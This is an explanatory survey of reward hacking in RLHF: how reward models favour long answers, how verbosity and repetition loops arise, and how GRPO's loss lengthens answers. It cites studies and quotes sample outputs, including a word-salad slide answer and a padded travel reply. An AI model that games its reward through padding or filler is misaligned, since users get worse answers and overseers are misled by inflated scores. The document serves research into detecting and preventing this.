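# Reward shaping and reference-model constraints against verbosity and repetition in RLHF

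## How preference training works and what goes wrong in its outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can also raise its score without improving its answers, by writing more, repeating itself or using phrases that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers mainly defend against this by changing the score used in training, which is called reward shaping, or by penalising the model for moving away from an earlier, frozen version of itself, called the reference model.

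RLHF suits aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as making a letter of condolence tactful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of today's post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. RLHF contributes largely to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify.

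### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It continues a prompt instead of answering it. Given "What is the capital of France?", in Lambert's example, it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

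People then compare answers. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one; for InstructGPT this stage covered 33,000 prompts. A comparison gives only an order, though, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, supplies one. It gives each answer y a score r and ties the chance of a preference to the difference between the scores:

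P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 4 means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, so misordered pairs influence the fit most. The fitted model still gets many pairs wrong. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a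 reward model that ordered about 70% of unseen pairs correctly.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes, and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average reward. On its own it would favour any text with a high score, nonsense included. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets the price: a large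 β holds the policy close to its starting point and a small one leaves it free to pursue reward. The penalty takes no account of quality, so a departure of a given size costs the same whether it improves the answer or ruins it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this stage. It trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each point in an answer. PPO then makes tokens more probable when the outcome is better than predicted and less probable when it is worse. It also clips the updates so that one batch of answers cannot move the policy very far.

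DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm normalizes each answer's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Its loss is derived from the exact optimum of the objective above and can be computed directly from the stored comparisons. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, with each probability taken relative to the reference model's.

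### Reward hacking and the faults it produces

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the quality developers want as r\* and the reward they can measure as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is a poor measure of quality. The divergence between reward and quality is easiest to see on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained models on mathematical reasoning and saw the reward keep rising as accuracy fell.

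In ordinary prose the faults are harder to pin down, partly because people use "too long" and "repetitive" for several different things. Length is only a count, while verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs. If an administrator asks how to move a company's database to a new server without losing any records, a good answer may run to two thousand words, with every command, every check and a way to undo the move if something fails. That answer is long but not verbose, because cutting any of it would leave the administrator worse off. A forty-word reply to "Is 2028 a leap year?" is probably verbose.

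*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) turns this idea into a benchmark, YapBench, which measures how much longer an answer is than the shortest sufficient one. Models tend to respond at length even to prompts with so little information that a short request for clarification would do. Many also add context, qualifiers or restatements when answering questions written to need only a short answer. On one-line technical requests, much of the excess comes from formatting and explanation. Newer or more capable models were not consistently briefer.

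Repetition is the reuse of the same words or phrases within one answer beyond what serves a purpose. In the extreme case, the model loops endlessly. Some requests call for reuse. A sea shanty, for example, should repeat its refrain word for word after each verse, but printing the refrain sixty times without reaching the second verse is repetition. A count of repeated words therefore can't identify repetition unless the request is also considered. An answer can also be verbose without being repetitive, because a model can pad it with new sentences throughout.

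A model can also give answers that are too similar to one another, which a reader of a single answer cannot see. For example, ten users might ask for a name for the hero of a novel and all get the same one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to expect this from RLHF. If people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the Bradley-Terry model will represent their preference as close to even, but the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective will pick one of the words nearly every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Not all fine-tuning has this effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning could leave a model either less or more varied than its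 target, depending on the model and the data.

Fu and colleagues print two examples of reward hacking. Both come from Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, after PPO on the unmodified reward. In the first, a user is preparing a slide presentation on VLSI (the technique of putting very many transistors on one chip) in aerospace and defence, and asks for an introduction slide, an overview slide and any other useful content. The answer begins "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and goes on to mention "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "holographic compass landmarks". It strings together technical and aerospace words with almost no meaning. Presumably such words had correlated with high scores, and the policy kept using them but stopped forming coherent sentences.

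The second answer is fluent enough that a hurried reader might accept it. The user wants to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. Instead of comparing prices, the response is padded with praise for the Caribbean as a wonderful choice and descriptions of its beaches, clear water, snorkelling, spas, golf and horse riding. Neither text is repetitive in the sense above, so a check for repeated phrases would probably miss both.

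Two chosen examples cannot show how common such failures are, but the same experiments give some idea. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test instructions, the supervised model's answers averaged 899 in length, in the benchmark's own units. One pass of PPO on the unmodified reward more than doubled that to 2,008, and a judge then preferred the new answers to the supervised model's in only 0.37% of comparisons. This collapse was close to total, and most runs go less badly.

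### How researchers measure the faults

The simplest measure is a token count. It is cheap and exact, and it cannot tell the database guide from the Caribbean brochure.

For repetition, researchers count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and compute

repetition-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The sentence "the plan is good and the plan is cheap" has nine words and therefore eight pairs of adjacent words. "The plan" and "plan is" each occur twice, which leaves six distinct pairs, so repetition-2 is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. Its seven three-word runs include six distinct ones, so repetition-3 is about 0.14. All six four-word runs differ, so repetition-4 is zero. By contrast, a loop of "very good" written fifty times has 99 pairs but only two distinct ones, so its repetition-2 is about 0.98.

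The choice of n matters, and some researchers combine several values. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) multiplies the shares of distinct n-grams for n = 2, 3 and 4 and subtracts the product from one. The sentence about the plan would score 0.36 on this measure.

Repetition scores need a baseline. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), normal texts had an average repetition-2 score of 0.45, against 0.99 for deliberately repetitive ones. Any text of some length reuses pairs such as "of the", and longer texts have more chances to do so, which makes it hard to compare scores for answers of very different lengths. The script also affects the score. In the same paper, ten Japanese novels averaged 0.60 in normal writing and 0.78 when the same text was spelled out entirely in syllabic characters.

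A low repetition score doesn't prove quality either. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) compared several text generators, none trained with RLHF, on passages of 1,024 tokens. One had a repetition-4 of only 0.03% but scored poorly on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles a reference collection of real text. Another scored well on MAUVE with a repetition-4 of 7.33%.

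Quality is usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, now often a language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. Fu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position, and counted a tie as half a win. They also checked one of their judges, GPT-5-nano, against people. Two of the authors labelled 200 comparisons and agreed with each other on 78% and with the model on about 75%, though the sample is small and the labellers were not independent of the study.

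A win rate rewards verbosity if the judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, its win rate was 64.3%.

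The length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three quantities: which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length between the two answers. The length difference passes through a function that flattens out, so each further increase in the difference has less effect. The win rate is the predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over all the instructions.

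With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction narrowed the range less for some other models. Claude 2.1 had ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% across the same prompts, and still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% afterward. Part of that spread may be real, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the length limits in its instructions.

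Another limitation is that the regression measures an answer's length but not what the extra words contribute. If a model wins on harder questions because its longer answers cover more, the regression attributes some of that advantage to the length term, and removing the term discards it along with any advantage from padding.

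## Why reward models favour long answers

The claim that verbosity is a reward hack has three parts: the reward rises with length, training therefore moves the policy towards longer answers, and the extra length is worth less to readers than the increase in reward suggests. Any one of these could be true without the others. For instance, long answers might score higher because they are better, and a policy might become wordy for reasons unrelated to its reward.

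Researchers noticed early on that answers get longer after RLHF, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the growth in detail in *A Long Way to Go*, using Llama-7B, a small open model of the time, and three different sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which human annotators judged paragraph-length answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes is treated as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short dialogue replies, none of them judged by humans. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the one written under a prompt asking for something unhelpful is labelled as worse.

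### A slight tilt in the labels, a strong one in the reward

Always choosing the longer answer in each pair matches the preference labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Random choice would match them 50% of the time, so the labels favour longer answers, but only slightly.

Singhal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set of eight. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. These can be roughly converted to percentages like those above. If length and reward were jointly normal, the longer of two answers would get the higher reward with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

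| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pairs in which the reward would favour the longer answer (approximate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

The reward models therefore follow length much more closely than the labels do. A weak cue can decide the whole ranking if the model fails to learn stronger ones, and correlation measures how consistently reward follows length, regardless of how large the differences in reward are. If a reward model learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, the best-fitting score would put the longer answer ahead by only ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. But the longer answer would always score higher, because nothing else would affect the scores.

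Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded a margin for each training pair: the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, averaged over all passes but the first. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the models hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. Only a few pairs had large margins. The researchers grouped the pairs by margin and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one. This share rose steadily with the margin, from a minority of the pairs the models got confidently wrong to a majority of those they got confidently right. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few "easy" pairs, which can be ranked by length alone, dominate what the model learns.

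The pattern fits that account but doesn't prove it, since any reward model that relied on length would produce large margins on pairs that differ in length. Removing the easy pairs is a more direct test. When the researchers retrained on roughly half of the data, keeping pairs with low confidence, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it remained at 0.62. The imbalance in the labels therefore explains much of the bias on WebGPT and Stack, while the bias on RLCD has a cause that is harder to identify.

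Wang and colleagues attribute the tilt towards long answers to the difficulty of rating. People often struggle to judge a complex answer, and length looks like thoroughness. This can't be the whole explanation, because RLCD has the strongest tilt of the three and no human raters. Its tilt presumably arises because a model asked to be unhelpful tends to write less. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treat length as a confounder, which varies with quality in the data and is much easier for a reward model to learn. They also point out that developers may miss the problem because held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so a reward model that relies on length still scores well on them.

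The direction of the bias depends on what people are judging. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons for harmlessness. Brief refusals are rarely harmful, and this model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

PPO increased the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward also rose. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the increase in reward came from length.

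They sorted the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average reward of the supervised model's answers from that of the PPO model's answers. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, to get the gain at equal length. They then divided this by the overall gain.

In a hypothetical example, a supervised model writes 90 answers of about 100 tokens, with an average reward of 0, and 10 answers of about 200 tokens, with an average reward of 1. After PPO, it writes 10 of the shorter answers and 90 of the longer ones, and the average reward at each length is unchanged. The overall average rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only because more of the answers are long.

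On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 when comparing answers of equal length, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its supervised model already wrote answers close to the length limit, which left PPO little room to gain by writing more. Technical questions may also give the reward model more to judge besides length.

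The 2% figure is also unreliable because PPO had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies trained with a stronger KL penalty, whose answer lengths overlapped more with the supervised model's. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The exact figures vary between the analyses, but length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

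A length-biased reward does not always make a policy's answers longer. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ran PPO on a three-billion-parameter model, using a reward model whose scores rose strongly with length. The average answer length on AlpacaEval barely changed, from 2,061 to 2,048. Their supervised model was already wordy, which may have left less room for its answers to grow.

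### A reward for length alone

If length accounts for so much of the reward, it is natural to ask what the rest of the reward model contributes. Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that ignores the text entirely:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The reward is 1 when the answer has exactly L tokens and falls evenly to zero as the answer shrinks to nothing or grows to twice that length. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and ran PPO as before. As a cruder comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

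A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the supervised model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
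| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training with the length-only reward worked about as well as training with a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons, and on WebGPT it produced answers half as long.

The simulated annotators may be biased towards long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but this probably doesn't fully explain the length-only policy's wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples (bottom row of the table) was longer than the length-only policy's answer but won much less often, so training for length must have changed something besides length. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and nonsense, so the policy could only write more by being more descriptive. Consistent with this, when they removed the penalty, the policy's advantage shrank on WebGPT and almost disappeared on RLCD.

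The two policies have similar win rates over the supervised model, but nobody compared them with each other, and they may have improved in different ways, which complicates the case against the learned reward. Still, the experiment shows that a 58% win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value, since a policy trained with a formula that ignores what the answer says reaches 56%.

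### Whether the extra length is worth having

Extra words often carry information that readers want, but not always, as two of the WebGPT answers that Singhal and colleagues print illustrate.

In the first example, the question is which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model wrongly picks paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails and adds a long explanation of why the other options fail. This answer is clearly better for a student, though parts of it are clumsy. In the second example, someone asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The supervised model answers in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer is seven sentences long. It covers the discomfort of moving, the danger of falling, medical conditions and lifestyle changes, but teaches the reader nothing more and ends with the silly conclusion that staying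 in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

Like the length-controlled win rate, the stratified analysis can't distinguish these cases, because it only counts improvement among answers of the same length. Human readers also didn't judge the trained models' answers. The 2023 experiments therefore support the claims that the reward rises with length and that PPO exploits this, but they don't show how much of the added length was padding. Measuring that requires answers with the same content at different lengths.

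Kim and colleagues took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly the longer one, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers to a different length without changing their meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler, repeated sentences and roundabout phrases. A classifier discarded rewrites that had changed the meaning. They classed a pair as length-biased if the reward model reversed its ranking in more than half of the rewritten comparisons, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this criterion. The figure applies only to pairs selected because the longer answer had won, and to one small reward model. Some of the reversals may also be legitimate, because it is hard to shorten an answer without losing anything.

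In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared preference models with human judges. They rewrote answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena to make them wordier, then rewrote those versions to remove the added wordiness, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. The preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and their choices on length differed substantially from those of the human majority. Language models acting as judges also showed some of their largest differences from the human majority on length.

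Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four other features in the same way, including jargon and vagueness. Across all five, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice, so people mildly disliked the features that raised the score.

Their rewrites add some content as well as padding. One example expands a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words. Much of the increase is bloat such as "muscular fortification", but the longer version also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. People prefer the longer answer on some prompts, and correcting for length does damage in those cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of removing the effect of length from a reward model more than doubled its errors on such prompts.

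There is therefore good evidence that reward models, on average, reward length too much. It doesn't show that a given long answer is padded, or that length should have no effect on reward.

### Length bias in current reward models

Reward models have changed a great deal since 2023, and their developers now know about length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models. One is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four are recent and at or near the top of the standard rankings.

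Their main test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they prepared a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. They then counted how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, which padding should not affect.

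They also measured the correlation between reward and length in two ways. They calculated a pooled correlation across answers to many different prompts. For the within-prompt correlation, they used 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the result over prompts.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, padded | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
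| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The older model has an extreme bias towards long answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it appears accurate when the correct one is padded. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Padding a correct solution makes each of them more likely to score a short incorrect one above it, and the AllenAI model's accuracy falls almost to chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. They apparently overcorrected.

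A pooled correlation can arise even if the reward model doesn't favour length itself, for example if requests for essays attract long answers with high scores and trivial questions attract short answers with low ones. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of some answers to a prompt at the expense of other answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training. Singhal and colleagues reported within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, while those for the recent models range from −0.06 to 0.13. The comparison is loose because the prompts and answers were different, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large drop.

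It is too early to call the problem solved. Length is about the easiest thing for a policy to change, so even a weak link between length and reward can raise its score over a long training run. The link also reappears in newer kinds of reward. Some developers now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Longer answers to a prompt met more of these criteria, while criteria that require an answer to avoid something showed no such link, and policies trained on the rubrics with GRPO came to write longer answers. If a rubric for a recipe, for instance, gives credit for mentioning storage, substitutions and allergies, a policy can score higher by mentioning all three every time. Wang and colleagues describe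 a similar bias in process reward models, which score reasoning step by step and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

### Length growth that comes from the loss

Answers can also grow longer when the reward ignores length. The clearest case is training on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, and the model's answers grew longer as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that part of this growth came from a division in the GRPO formula, though many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to think things through.

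An answer's advantage, A, is its score normalized within its group. GRPO averages over the answer's tokens, so each token in an answer of n tokens gets a weight of A/n, ignoring clipping and the factors that all answers share.

In this example, one question has four answers, two right and two wrong. Each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The last column gives the result when the formula divides by a constant instead, here the average length of 250 tokens.

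| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.0040 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.0040 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.0040 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0040 |

Under GRPO, both wrong answers carry the same total penalty of −1, but the long one has four times as many tokens, so training pushes down each of its tokens only a quarter as hard. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token. Dividing by a constant instead of by answer length gives every token in a wrong answer the same push, so the long answer's total penalty is four times that of the short one.

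For right answers, the division instead favours brevity, since each token of the short answer gets four times the credit. The net effect therefore depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct answers would favour short ones, while training only on wrong answers would favour long ones. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) expects a hard training set to push the model towards longer answers until it can solve most of the set. Consistent with this, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers from one small Qwen model tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO.

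The same effect occurs when answers can't be checked as right or wrong. If a reward model provides the scores, answers that score below the group's average are penalised, and the long ones are penalised less, just as long wrong answers are.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. (DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives every token equal weight.) Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using competition mathematics problems. With both methods, answers lengthened while the reward was climbing, so some of the growth seems to accompany better results. As the reward levelled off, the GRPO model's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter with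 Dr. GRPO.

Switching to Dr. GRPO shortens answers more than it improves accuracy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from the switch, and Liu and colleagues themselves claim only that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens for similar accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the change when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

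Liu and colleagues also found this division outside GRPO, in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the original PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence fills a context of fixed length.

One of the five is TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so the loss may have contributed to the growth in length they attributed to the reward. But answers did not get longer when they ran PPO on the harmlessness reward, which fell slightly with length, and this suggests that the loss was not the main cause.

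## How repetition arises

Repetition can start in the language model or in the reward. A language model can fall into a loop even before preference training, because each repeat of a phrase makes the next one more probable. A reward model may score repetitive text as highly as text without repetition, in which case reinforcement learning does not remove the repetition and may increase it.

### Self-reinforcing loops

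At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and searches for the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0, sampling becomes nearly the same as greedy decoding.

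In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that the most probable text is often bland, incoherent or repetitive. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a high-probability continuation, began a sentence about the researchers and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling avoided the repetition but produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. In human writing, the probability of successive words varies widely, so a search for the most probable continuation leads away from ordinary prose.

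Holtzman and colleagues also noticed a feedback effect. A phrase such as "I don't know" became more probable each time it appeared, as did the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence 100 times and recorded the probability of every word in each copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. The probability rose fastest in sentences that were probable from the start. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, so it is especially prone to loops.

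Consecutive repeats make up only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text, so it can't have learned to repeat itself just by matching how often people do. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy from earlier text as a shortcut, which is often right because names and set phrases recur throughout a document. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues found a strong correlation between degeneration and repetition in the training data. They greatly reduced degeneration by selectively blocking the model's attention to repeated words during training.

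Even very rare loops in the data could be enough to cause repetition. Suppose that one text in a thousand repeats a single sentence to the end, and that in all other texts a sentence is followed by a copy of itself 1% of the time. A model that predicted these texts perfectly would give a first repeat a probability of about 1.1%. After one repeat, the text is much more likely to be a loop, so the probability of another repeat rises to 10%. After two repeats it is 91%, and after three it is 99.9%.

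Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, saw something similar in a small model that learned to find paths through a graph. They made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. This hardly changed the model's behaviour early in a path, but once the model had gone round a loop several times, the probability of another round rose towards 1.

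### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times.

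| Model | Answers that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The threshold is deliberately strict. When the researchers instead counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, the figure for the smallest OpenThinker model rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed several times.

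Looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, which is why most developers of these models advise against greedy decoding. Only one pair of models allows a comparison before and after reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a light round of reinforcement learning, and the two loop about equally often.

The OpenThinker models learned by imitating QwQ-32B, so a perfect imitation would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to imperfect learning. At a given point in a proof, the training data might continue with the right next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model can't distinguish the right step from four other candidates, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable single action, so greedy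 decoding chooses it every time the same situation recurs.

They built a path-finding puzzle with these proportions and trained a small model on it. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.48% of attempts, although guessing among the five paths would have succeeded 20% of the time. A higher temperature can stop endless repetition but still leave the output too long. In a version of the puzzle that also allowed wrong turns, raising the temperature to 1 broke most of the loops, but the model still took 67.4 steps on average, where a perfect learner would take 24.6.

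Some loops don't fit this account. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found and presented the answer, then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Reward training seems to act on this inherited tendency more than it creates a new one. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified small sets of internal units whose activity correlates with repetition and tracked them through further training. Supervised fine-tuning substantially altered the structure of that activity, whereas reward optimisation mostly preserved it and changed how often the model entered it and how strongly it affected the output. If this holds widely, a model that has stopped repeating itself under one reward could start again under another.

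### Rewards that overlook repetition

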